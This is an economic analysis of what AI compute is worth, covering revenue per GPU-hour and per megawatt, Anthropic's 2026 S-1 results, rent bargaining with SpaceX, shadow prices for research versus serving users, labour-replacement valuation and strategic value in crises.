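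This discount doesn't necessarily reduce the revenue from a chip. At Opus 5.5's prices, 300,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost $1.22 without caching. If 90% of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price, the cost falls to about 25 cents. But Galaxy estimates that reusing 90% of a prompt cuts the chip time per request to about a tenth. The chip can then serve about ten times as many requests at a fifth of the price, which doubles revenue per GPU-hour if there are enough customers to fill the time.

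Batch discounts work in a similar way. Customers who can wait up to 24 hours pay half price, and the seller runs their jobs when the chips would otherwise be idle. If full-price work fills 60% of the hours and batch work fills another 30%, the average price is a sixth lower than with full-price work alone, but income per available hour is 25% higher.

Free users add to the token count without adding to revenue, apart from any advertising. If they use a fifth of the tokens, revenue per GPU-hour is a fifth lower than the formula implies. Revenue per token is harder to estimate for subscribers, because they pay a fixed fee however much they use. At Opus 5.5's blended rate of 80 cents per million tokens, $20 a month would buy 25 million tokens. A subscriber who uses 50 million pays half that rate, and one who uses 5 million pays five times as much. Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue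 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

### Checking the $50 million per megawatt

Dividing a lab's total revenue by its capacity avoids these estimates of throughput and discounts. The best-known figure of this kind is $50 million in revenue per megawatt a year for Anthropic, against a compute cost of $10 million to $15 million. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote *AI Value Capture*, gave the figure in August in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, and *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) helped spread it.

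Patel said revenue had gone "as high as" $50 million per megawatt, so the figure is a peak. Later in the conversation, Patel spoke of $30 million to $40 million "today", and of more than $60 million when imagining SpaceX's sales pitch to Anthropic. At $50 million, the 100-megawatt block would earn $5 billion a year, or about $11.90 per GPU-hour.

We can check this against Anthropic's filed revenue. Patel put the company's capacity at just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and more than 5 at the end. 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's compute deals and also got 2 gigawatts for the start of the year. The table assumes steady growth from 2 to 5 gigawatts over the year and uses Patel's estimate that 40% of a lab's compute goes to inference.

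| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue at a yearly rate | Average capacity | Per megawatt, whole fleet | Per megawatt of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $18.9 billion | 2.4 GW | $8 million | $20 million |
| Second | $46.2 billion | 3.1 GW | $15 million | $37 million |
| Third | $67.8 billion | 3.9 GW | $17.5 million | $44 million |

The $50 million figure is therefore plausible for the chips that serve customers, but nearly three times too high for the whole fleet. A second check that doesn't use the capacity estimate gives a similar answer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. If a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million, revenue was $17 million to $26 million per megawatt overall, or $43 million to $65 million per megawatt of inference.

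The 40% share in both checks comes from Patel, and a different share would change the last column in proportion. Patel also counts as Anthropic's the machines that Amazon uses to run Claude for its own cloud customers, and Anthropic may not pay for those in the same way.

Averaged over the whole fleet, revenue of $17.5 million per megawatt is about $4.20 per GPU-hour at the block's ratio of chips to power. November's rental index was $7.59, so Anthropic's revenue could not have covered the cost of renting its entire fleet at that price.

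### Anthropic's results for 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, came out on 26 October. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported. The results are in billions of dollars, except for the ratio and the margin:

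| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.67 | about −12% |
| Second | 11.56 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 0.97 | 19% |
| Third | 16.96 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.57 | 15% |

Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives the first-quarter costs and margins. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year compute bill of $8.945 billion, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives the adjusted profit of $1.62 billion. Tully notes that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was still earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute.

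Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute and $2.0 billion recorded for matching employees' donations. Short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under the company's multi-year contracts, made up about half of its compute spending. Price cuts and contract discounts also lowered revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

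### How an 85% margin fits with an operating loss

After the October filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* drew attention to a much higher margin. Compute and infrastructure took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, so the 85% figure must leave out most of that spending. It most likely subtracts only the cost of running models for paying customers.

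On that reading, a margin of 85% and an operating loss are compatible. If the margin had held in the third quarter, the accounts would have looked like this:

| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 | 16.96 |
| Serving paying customers, at 15% of revenue | 2.54 | 14.41 |
| All other compute and infrastructure | 7.32 | 7.09 |
| Donation matching | 2.00 | 5.09 |
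| Staff, sales and everything else | 5.66 | −0.57 |

The split of compute between the second and third rows is inferred, but the total isn't. With Patel's 40% share, serving customers would cost $3.9 billion and the margin would be 77%. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that the margin was over 70%, up from 38% earlier in the year. The exact result depends on how a lab accounts for free users, idle chips and machines that switch between inference and research.

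Each measure includes different costs, so each is useful for a different question. The 85% margin is the closest to what a chip earns while it serves customers, but it leaves out the cost of developing the model that attracts them. Revenue per dollar of compute includes training and research, but not staff or sales. The 15% adjusted margin includes staff and sales but leaves out the donations and stock-based pay, though paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders. The operating loss includes everything except financing and tax. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is almost no use for judging the chips, since $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

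OpenAI's latest audited figures, for 2025, became public through reporting by Ed Zitron that the *Financial Times* verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Patel estimated that OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which implies revenue of at least $6.5 million per megawatt. The true figure was higher because OpenAI's average capacity over the year was smaller. Patel expected that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter of 2026.

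Comparing the two labs' revenue per chip requires care because a lab that sells through a cloud company can record either the full price or only what remains after the cloud company's share. A lab that records the full price appears to earn more from the same chips. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would closely scrutinize Anthropic's choice.

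### How much of the revenue belongs to the chips

Suppose a lab uses the 100-megawatt block entirely for paying customers and earns $5 billion a year, Patel's peak rate. The block would rent for $3.2 billion a year on November's index. The remaining $1.8 billion has to cover the lab's other costs and any profit.

If the lab could rent identical chips the next day, the block would be worth only as much to the lab as its $3.2 billion rent, however good the model is.

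If no other chips exist, the lab loses the whole $5 billion but saves the costs that stop when the sales stop, such as customer support, payment fees and commissions to cloud companies. If those come to $0.5 billion, an invented figure, the block is worth $4.5 billion. Training costs don't reduce this amount, because the lab can't recover that money by giving up the chips.

The lab needs the chips to earn any of its $4.5 billion, but that doesn't mean all of it should be credited to them. The model is also needed for $1.3 billion of it, because without the model the chips would earn only their $3.2 billion rent. Crediting each with the income that would be lost without it would count that $1.3 billion twice, for a total of $5.8 billion.

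The lab's sales staff and brand also contribute to the income. One way to divide joint income among several inputs is the Shapley value, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much income each adds. Suppose the block earns $3.2 billion alone, $3.8 billion with the lab's model but not its sales staff and brand, $3.5 billion with the staff and brand but only an open-weight model, and $4.5 billion with everything. Without the chips, the model, staff and brand earn nothing. Averaged over the six possible orders, the chips' share is $3.78 billion, the model's is $0.43 billion, and the staff and brand's is $0.28 billion.

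The Shapley value is a consistent rule for dividing income, but it isn't a market price. A lab that can rent identical chips for $3.2 billion has no reason to pay $3.78 billion. The chips' technical contribution doesn't set their price. Nishball and colleagues found that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup in 8-bit arithmetic, while a GB300 cost only about 70% more to own. Most of that gain went to the companies using the chips and to their customers. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could have charged much more.

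Open-weight models give some direct evidence of what a model is worth to the companies that run it. According to Galaxy, some developers let cloud companies see a new model about ten days before its release, in return for 15–30% of what the clouds later earn from selling it by the token. If cloud companies will pay that much for a ten-day head start, exclusive rights to a frontier model should be worth considerably more.

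A lab's revenue can change when a rival's model improves, which is further evidence that revenue per chip depends partly on the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several Opus releases and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. Growth slowed even though Anthropic's chips were no worse than before. Patel likewise expects revenue per megawatt to depend heavily on which lab has the best model and is free to release it.

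### How bargaining divides the difference

When a lab has no good substitute for the block, its owner can ask for more than the index rent. The result depends on what each side could do without a deal:

rent = owner's alternative + *b* × (most the lab would pay − owner's alternative)

Here *b* is the owner's share of the gain, between 0 and 1. With equal bargaining power, *b* is 0.5. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

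| If there is no deal | Lowest rent the owner accepts | Highest rent the lab pays | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab rents identical chips; the owner finds another tenant | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.20 |
| The lab rents dearer chips for 3.8; the owner finds another tenant | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.50 |
| The lab has no other chips; the owner finds another tenant | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.85 |
| The lab has no other chips; the owner has no other tenant | 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.35 |

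In the last case, the owner would accept any rent above the block's running costs of about $0.2 billion. An owner with only one possible tenant can therefore get less than the index rent, even when the tenant badly needs the chips.

SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google show how much a supplier in a strong bargaining position can charge. Patel estimates the rent at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. If the ordinary rent is $12.5 million and the most a lab could pay is $50 million, SpaceX got between a third and three-quarters of the difference. The true share was probably higher, because the labs had other costs to cover, which reduced what they could pay for compute.

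SpaceX could do this because it built the capacity before looking for a tenant. Patel explains that most cloud companies have to find a customer first, because lenders want a signed customer before they finance a data centre. These companies therefore have to agree on a price before they have any chips to withhold. For this reason, Patel expected most compute to keep renting for less than $20 million per megawatt through the end of 2027, even if labs earned several times that.

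For the same reason, rents can rise only so far. At SpaceX's earlier rate of $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips, which Parekh reported, the block would cost $6.5 billion a year, more than the $5 billion it earns even at Patel's peak. At the later rate of about $11, it would cost $4.6 billion. A lab might pay more than a chip's average revenue for a few months, to finish a training run or avoid losing customers, but not across its whole fleet.

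A lab could not keep paying even $4.5 billion in rent, because it also has to pay for its next model. Galaxy notes that no frontier model since GPT-4 has held the lead for more than 100 days. If 60% of a lab's compute goes to training and research, the revenue from each 100 megawatts serving customers also has to cover another 150 megawatts. Those 150 cost about $1.9 billion a year at $12.5 million per megawatt, which leaves $2.6 billion to rent the 100 that serve customers. A lab with these finances could pay the $3.2 billion rate for some of its capacity but not all of it, which fits Anthropic's third-quarter loss.

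### What one more chip would earn

Average revenue per chip usually overstates what an additional chip would bring in. To sell more, a lab generally has to lower its price or accept less valuable work. Suppose it sells 100 units of compute at $10 each, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%. To sell 101 units, it has to charge $9.95 for all of them. Revenue rises from $1,000 to about $1,005, so the extra unit brings in about $5, half the average. In general,

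revenue from one more unit = price × (1 − 1/*e*)

where *e* is again the percentage increase in sales from a 1% price cut. At an *e* of 2, a second 100-megawatt block would add $2.5 billion in revenue, not $5 billion. A lab that looked only at its average would rent the second block for $3.2 billion and lose $0.7 billion a year, before any other costs.

Selling more leaves revenue unchanged if *e* is 1 and reduces it if *e* is below 1. Galaxy estimates that a 10% price cut currently increases token use by only 0.5–0.7%, though it expects automated agents to respond much more strongly than people waiting for a reply. Labs can partly avoid this problem by lowering prices only for new or less urgent work, through batch discounts and cheaper models. An extra chip can then bring in some revenue without reducing what existing customers pay.

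An extra chip earns nothing if the existing chips can already meet demand. Average revenue per chip can instead understate what an extra chip would earn, because it mixes old chips with new ones. A GB300 added to a fleet of H100s could earn far more than the fleet's average chip if there is enough demand.

In a shortage, one more chip can bring in as much revenue as the average chip. If a lab keeps its price fixed and turns customers away, it can use a new chip to serve the people still waiting without cutting its price. The new chip earns the average when the existing chips are fully used, the waiting customers would pay the posted price, and their requests take about as much chip time as everyone else's. Anthropic was probably close to this situation in the spring of 2026, when limited compute led it to restrict some subscribers' access, as Nishball and colleagues describe.

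Anthropic's accounts suggest that each extra dollar spent on compute brought in less revenue by the summer. Revenue rose by about $3.15 for each additional dollar of compute spending between the first and second quarters, and by $1.25 between the second and third. We can't tell from these figures how much the new chips earned, because better models and new customers also raised revenue on the old ones. The later figure is low partly because chips rented short-term were so expensive. Patel also thinks Anthropic had begun putting more of its new capacity into research, where a chip earns no revenue until the next model is on sale.

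## Opportunity cost: what the capacity could do instead

Leading AI labs use most of their chips for research and training. This work brings in no immediate revenue, but the labs expect it to earn more later than the chips would earn now by serving customers. The forgone earnings are the opportunity cost of that work. Every hour of chip time has an opportunity cost, even if nobody pays for that hour.

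### Dividing a fixed number of GPU-hours

Suppose a lab controls the 100-megawatt block, with its 420 million GPU-hours a year, and can't get any more. It can use the hours to serve paying users, train its next model or run research experiments, or it can rent them to another company. Returns diminish in the first three uses. For example, the lab would serve its best-paying customers and test its most promising ideas first.

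If *u*, *t*, *r* and *m* are the hours for users, training, research and renting out, the lab's problem is to

maximise *U*(*u*) + *T*(*t*) + *R*(*r*) + *p* × *m*, where *u* + *t* + *r* + *m* = 420 million

Here *U*, *T* and *R* are the total values of the hours in each use, and *p* is the market rent. If the last hour were worth $12 in research and $8 in serving users, moving one hour to research would gain the lab $4. The lab should keep moving hours until no such gain is left. At that point

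*U*′(*u*) = *T*′(*t*) = *R*′(*r*) = *λ*

where the prime means the value of the last hour in that use. The common value *λ* is the shadow price, the amount that one more GPU-hour would add to the lab's total. The lab rents hours out only if *p* is at least as high as *λ*.

The table uses November's index rent of $7.59 and invented values for everything else.

| Use | Value of the last hour, after *x* million hours | Best number of hours | Value of the last hour |
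|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 22 − *x*/15 | 180 million | $10 |
| Training | 18 − *x*/15 | 120 million | $10 |
| Research | 16 − *x*/20 | 120 million | $10 |
| Renting out | 7.59 | none | $7.59 |

An hour of compute spent serving users is worth the extra revenue it brings in, minus costs such as customer support. An hour spent on training or research is worth the present value of the later profit it leads to, which the lab can only guess. Small errors in dividing the hours cost the lab little. Moving 30 million hours from research to users would lose it about $53 million, less than 1% of the block's total value of $6.1 billion.

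### When the shadow price differs from the rent

At a shadow price of $10 an hour, this lab would gain by renting more chips at $7.59. It would keep renting until its shadow price fell to $7.59, which would take another 120 million hours, or about 29 megawatts. The market rent is therefore the right measure of opportunity cost for a lab that can rent as much as it wants. If no chips are available, the shadow price stays at $10 and the shortage costs the lab about $145 million a year.

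Long delays have the same effect while they last. Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, but the chips were to arrive in stages. A lab waiting for such a delivery must divide the chips it already has among competing uses, regardless of the rent it has agreed to pay for later ones.

The shadow price can also fall below the rent. Suppose demand drops, so that the first hour spent serving paying users is worth $11 instead of $22. If the lab's lease forbids subletting, its shadow price is $6.70, and would be close to zero if demand fell so far that chips sat idle. If the lab can sublet, it should lease about 45 million hours to others, which raises the shadow price from $6.70 to $7.59.

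Once a lab has signed a lease, it owes the rent in all these cases, so the rent is no guide to what an hour of compute is worth to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic has fixed commitments to its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time.

### Anthropic's shortage

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10 times. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* links this growth to the usage limits that had frustrated customers. At those rates, demand about tripled in the quarter instead of growing about 1.8-fold, which put it almost 70% above plan. If Anthropic had bought just enough capacity for its plan, it would have been unable to serve about 40% of that demand.

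Nishball and colleagues report that Anthropic limited its coding agent to subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocked outside tools such as OpenClaw. They also say they would pay six times the announced price of Mythos, a stronger model, for a fast version of it ($150 per million input tokens and $750 per million output tokens).

Rationing shows that some customers wanted more at the posted price, but it doesn't prove that the shadow price was above the market rent. The heaviest subscribers pay the least per token, so a lab should favour better-paying customers over them even when chips are easy to rent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, but demand depends on the price, and a high enough price would reduce it to what the chips could serve.

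Anthropic's spending on extra capacity is stronger evidence. It blamed most of its third-quarter loss on $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which was much more expensive than capacity under its long-term contracts. A company has reason to pay such a premium only if it expects the extra capacity to be worth at least that much. Assuming the short-term rate was twice the long-term rate, the premium was $2.5 billion, more than four times the operating loss. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

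The loss doesn't show that Anthropic overpaid, because research done in the summer might not earn anything until the following year. But the shadow price of compute to Anthropic, meaning the value of one more hour, probably fell in the second half of 2026. Anthropic lowered some prices in the third quarter, which a lab turning customers away has little reason to do, although competition may have forced it. In November it returned chips to SpaceX, which had been charging $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips. An hour on the returned chips must have been worth less than $15.50 to Anthropic, unless it had found cheaper replacements.

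Anthropic is also trying to avoid the premium in future. According to Nolan, it expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres. Forlini puts the rent under the programme's five-year leases at $125.2 billion. Part of the programme's appeal is a more secure supply of compute, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic and could, in the filing's words, "prioritize their own compute needs."

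### SpaceX's surplus

SpaceX, by contrast, had spare capacity. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity that the users of Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, "never grew into." In a filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX describes using its compute for Grok "while also providing access to select compute capacity to third-party customers." According to WIRED, SpaceX also stated in the filing that it had enough capacity for its own training and inference as well as its leases.

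Renting out chips that would otherwise sit idle is a gain at any price above their running cost, but it is unclear how much of SpaceX's capacity was idle. Axios cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, and notes that this could reflect weak demand, inefficient use or both. Because memory speed limits text generation, a chip can be busy all day and still reach only a small share of its peak arithmetic speed. So SpaceX could not necessarily have leased out 89% of its chips without giving anything up.

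### How labs split compute between research and users

Labs rarely publish the split, but reported spending and Anthropic's prospectus give a rough picture:

| Lab and period | Total compute spending | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion, or 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion, or 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most of it |

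Epoch AI collected the totals for 2024 and 2025 from press reports and also gives the $4.1 billion figure. The first two percentages combine figures from different reports, so they could be off by several points. For 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. This fits the 85% margin reported for Anthropic. If serving customers took the remaining 15% of revenue in the first half, it cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill. Patel's estimate that 40% of a lab's compute goes to inference therefore looks too high for Anthropic, unless inference for free users and staff makes up the difference.

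Labs use only a minority of their research compute for the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending. They estimated the cost of each final run from the computation it needed, the likely efficiency of the chips and a chip rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs took about 10% of research compute at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

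These shares are averages, so they don't show what the last hour of compute was worth in each use. The usage limits are better evidence. Anthropic limited paying customers' use while keeping most of its compute on research, so it presumably valued the last hour of research compute at least as highly as the revenue it gave up. That revenue may have been small, since the limits applied to subscribers.

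A lab also can't move every chip from one use to another. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude for the customers of cloud companies, and Anthropic may not have been able to reassign it to research. For the rest, Anthropic built software that assigns work to different makes of chip at several cloud companies, which Forlini reports took years of investment. Capacity that a lab can't reassign has its own shadow price, which can be well below that of the rest of the fleet.

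### What an hour of research is worth

The value of GPU time used for research depends on how much profit the research leads to and how long the lab keeps that profit. Suppose a lab uses 100 million GPU-hours to develop a technique that cuts its $10 billion annual cost of serving customers by 20%, or $2 billion a year. If rivals copy the technique after six months and competition then passes the saving on to customers, the lab gains $1 billion, or $10 for each GPU-hour of research. If rivals need only two months, the lab gains $3.30 per GPU-hour and would have done better to rent the chips out at $7.59 an hour.

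Rivals can copy a lab's research advances quickly. Denain and Wu note that followers can learn from published work and rumours, or train on the leader's output. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. Copying reduces what research is worth to the lab that paid for it, but customers still benefit from lower costs, so an hour of research can be worth more to society than to the lab.

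AI systems now do a growing share of the research. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed.

When people do all the research, extra chips soon lose value because there aren't enough researchers to design experiments and interpret the results. When AI can do that work, extra chips supply researchers as well as experiments. In the example of the 100-megawatt block, suppose this makes the value of research hours decline a third as fast, by $1 for every 60 million hours instead of every 20 million. The best division changes as follows:

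| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for paying users | 180 million | 140 million |
| Hours for training | 120 million | 80 million |
| Hours for research | 120 million | 200 million |
| Shadow price | $10.00 | $12.67 |

Users get fewer hours although they are willing to pay as much as before. The effect would be smaller if something other than research labour became the limit, such as human decisions or the months a large training run takes.

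A lab earns no revenue from its strongest model if it keeps that model for internal use, so it's better to value that use by starting from what the same chips could earn otherwise. Suppose they could earn $20 an hour by selling the strongest model and $12 by selling an older one. If the lab is free to release the strongest model, internal use has to be worth at least $20 an hour to justify keeping the model private. If the lab considers the model too dangerous to release, internal use only has to be worth more than $12. Keeping the model private also stops rivals from training on its output, which adds to the value of internal use.

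There is a formula for the best split in a whole economy. The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, studies a future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds that the share of compute going to science should settle at

share = *g* / (*βρ* + (1 + *β*)*γg*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of compute, *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *γ* measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. If *g* is 30%, *ρ* is 2% and *γ* is 1, the share is 48% when *β* is 1 and 24% when *β* is 3. The share should start higher and fall to these levels if science starts out less advanced than its resources could support. The 60–74% in the labs' accounts might reflect such an early stage, but labs also do research to stay ahead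 of each other, which the formula leaves out.

### Valuing compute by the labour it replaces

A lab's shadow price counts only what the lab itself gains. To include the users' side, an appraiser can ask what the same work would cost if people did it:

value per GPU-hour = (tokens per hour ÷ tokens per task) × wages for the task

Nishball and colleagues report that their own firm, SemiAnalysis, used just under 5 billion tokens per employee each month and spent about 30% as much on tokens as on pay. At their estimated price of 99 cents per million tokens, that usage comes to about $59,400 per employee a year. Average pay would then be about $198,000 a year, or $99 an hour.

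In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned roughly $10 to $17 for each GPU-hour spent serving customers, if 25% to 40% of its compute went to serving them. At 99 cents per million tokens, each GPU would have handled about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens a second, most of them input read from the cache. At 3,000 tokens a second per GPU, the 100-megawatt block would handle 4.5 quadrillion tokens a year, enough for about 76,000 employees who use AI as heavily as those at SemiAnalysis.

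Nishball and colleagues describe tasks that once took tens of hours and cost thousands of dollars, and that now take a few dollars' worth of tokens. These examples may well be accurate, but most tokens can't be that productive. If every 5 million tokens replaced 20 hours of work, the results would be absurd. One GPU-hour would replace about $4,300 in wages, the block would replace $1.8 trillion a year, and each SemiAnalysis employee would be getting the work of 120 extra people from AI.

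A more cautious approach is to try several assumptions about how much work 5 billion tokens a month really replace:

| Work replaced | Per million tokens | Per GPU-hour | The block, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 of an employee | $0.99 | $10.70 | $4.5 billion |
| Half an employee | $1.65 | $17.80 | $7.5 billion |
| One employee | $3.30 | $35.60 | $15.0 billion |
| Two employees | $6.60 | $71.30 | $29.9 billion |

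Customers only break even in the first row, so a firm that keeps buying tokens presumably expects to do better. The owner of the chips receives only part of the money. If the tokens replaced one employee's work, customers would gain about $10.5 billion a year after paying the lab $4.5 billion. At November's index rent, the lab would pay about $3.2 billion of that $4.5 billion to the block's owner.

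### Why wages and the price of compute are linked

Restrepo's model explains why such large gaps between wages and compute costs might not last. In the model, people and computers can both supply any type of work:

work done = hours of labour + compute used ÷ *α*

where *α* is the amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work. The price of compute, *A*, is what one more unit would add to the economy's output. It is the shadow price again, for the economy instead of a single lab. An employer won't pay a person more than the cost of replacing them, so in the long run the wage can't exceed

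*A* × *α*

When computers also do a person's work, that person earns exactly what the compute to replace them would cost, based on the task they can do that takes the most compute. People in jobs that only humans do earn less, because otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

The SemiAnalysis figures can illustrate the link between wages and GPU rents. If 5 billion tokens a month fully replaced one employee, an hour of work would take about 2.8 GPU-hours, which rent for $21 at November's index price. The employee costs $99 an hour. Employers would switch to AI until the hourly wage fell to $21, the rent rose to $35.60 per GPU-hour, or both moved part of the way. The rent should move more if chips are scarce, and the wage should move more if they are plentiful.

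Restrepo describes two routes to that future. If compute limits automation, the value of compute declines gradually as the stock of chips grows, and each group of workers loses its least compute-intensive tasks first. If algorithms limit automation, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly, cutting some wages and sometimes raising the value of compute. The rise in rents after AI agents became useful in late 2025 looks more like the second case, although the chip shortage that followed fits the first.

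In the model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, because the stock of chips keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. That point is still distant by Restrepo's measure. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, which could perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a second. Even on the low estimate for the brain, people had about 3,000 times as much capacity as these chips. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about nine years to match that low estimate.

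In other models, wages change less smoothly. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can stay high while labour is scarce, then fall sharply once automation passes a threshold. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that all types of work cost about the same to automate. Moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, may take enormous amounts of compute to automate. People could then keep those jobs for a very long time, or permanently if compute stops growing, and labour would keep a share of income. Valuing compute by the wages it replaces is therefore more reliable for office work than for physical work.

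### Why replaced wages overstate the value

AI output often needs checking, and some of it is wrong. A 20-hour task at $99 an hour costs $1,980 in wages. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and a person needs three hours to check the result, the expected saving is 0.8 × $1,980 − $297 = $1,287, or 65% of the wage bill. If it succeeds half the time and checking takes six hours, the expected saving is $396, or 20%. Undetected errors would reduce the saving further.

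Checking also limits how much work AI can take over. At three hours per task, a person working 2,000 hours a year can check about 670 tasks, which would otherwise take nearly seven people. Beyond that point, more chips produce work that nobody has time to check, unless AI becomes reliable enough to go unchecked.

Customers may not want that much extra work either. Nishball and colleagues use AI partly for things they couldn't have done before. If a firm could have hired someone for a task but chose not to, the task was probably worth less to it than the wage. Some spending produces very little. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good "without the price tag." If a cheaper model can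 do the same job, the value of using the expensive one is only the difference in cost, however high the wage was.

The price of the work itself also falls as AI does more of it. A market report that once sold for $2,000 won't keep selling for that if any competitor can produce one for $50. Today's wages are a reasonable starting point for a single block, because the work of 76,000 employees is small compared with the market for office work, but they are a poor one for the whole industry. At the same rate of use, the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could do the work of 5.4 million such employees, which would cost about $1.1 trillion a year at $198,000 each. The price of analysis would fall long before customers had bought that much more of it.

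## When compute has strategic value beyond its price

Rents, revenue and replaced wages measure what compute is worth in ordinary times, when a customer who loses one supplier can buy from another. Governments also worry about times when no supplier will sell to them.

### Strategic value defined

Strategic value is what an asset is worth to a state or firm beyond its market price, because of what the holder could do with it, or stop others from doing, in a crisis when money can't buy a substitute. For one year,

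strategic value = *q* × (*k* × *B* + *D* − *R*)

Here *q* is the chance that such a crisis starts during the year, and *k* is the chance that the asset would still work for its holder in the crisis. *B* is the value of its work to the holder during the crisis, *D* is the harm the holder avoids by keeping it from a rival, and *R* is its ordinary rent over the same period.

Suppose a government sees a 2% chance each year of a six-month crisis in which it would need the 100-megawatt block to prevent $20 billion of losses. Six months' rent at November's index price is $1.6 billion. If the block were certain to work, its strategic value would be 0.02 × ($20 billion − $1.6 billion), or $368 million a year, about 12% on top of the annual rent. If it had only a 50% chance of working, its strategic value would be $168 million a year. All these inputs except the rent are invented, and nobody can estimate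 the real ones well, so the formula is more useful for finding which assumptions an argument depends on than for setting a price.

*D* is zero in this example because a rival could use other chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of world supply could do real harm if its holder could credibly take it offline. The block is less than 1% of the Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, measured by peak arithmetic speed.

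A high price doesn't by itself give an asset strategic value. A painting can sell for $100 million and be useless in a blockade. A large grid transformer costs far less than the data centre it supplies, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that North American buyers wait an average of more than two years for one. A utility that loses a transformer and has no spare can't quickly buy a replacement, even if it has the money.

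A data centre has strategic value only if the country could use it in a crisis to do something it couldn't otherwise do. Economic importance isn't enough. Restaurants employ millions of people, but when one closes its customers go elsewhere. Prestige isn't enough either, though it may be a government's main reason for wanting the region's largest data centre.

### Why the market price can miss it

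Buyers pay for compute only according to their own benefit. Suppose a power company uses AI to find flaws in its control software and would lose $5 million if the service stopped for a week. It won't pay more than $5 million to guarantee that week's service, even if an interruption would cause a blackout that cost the rest of the country $500 million.

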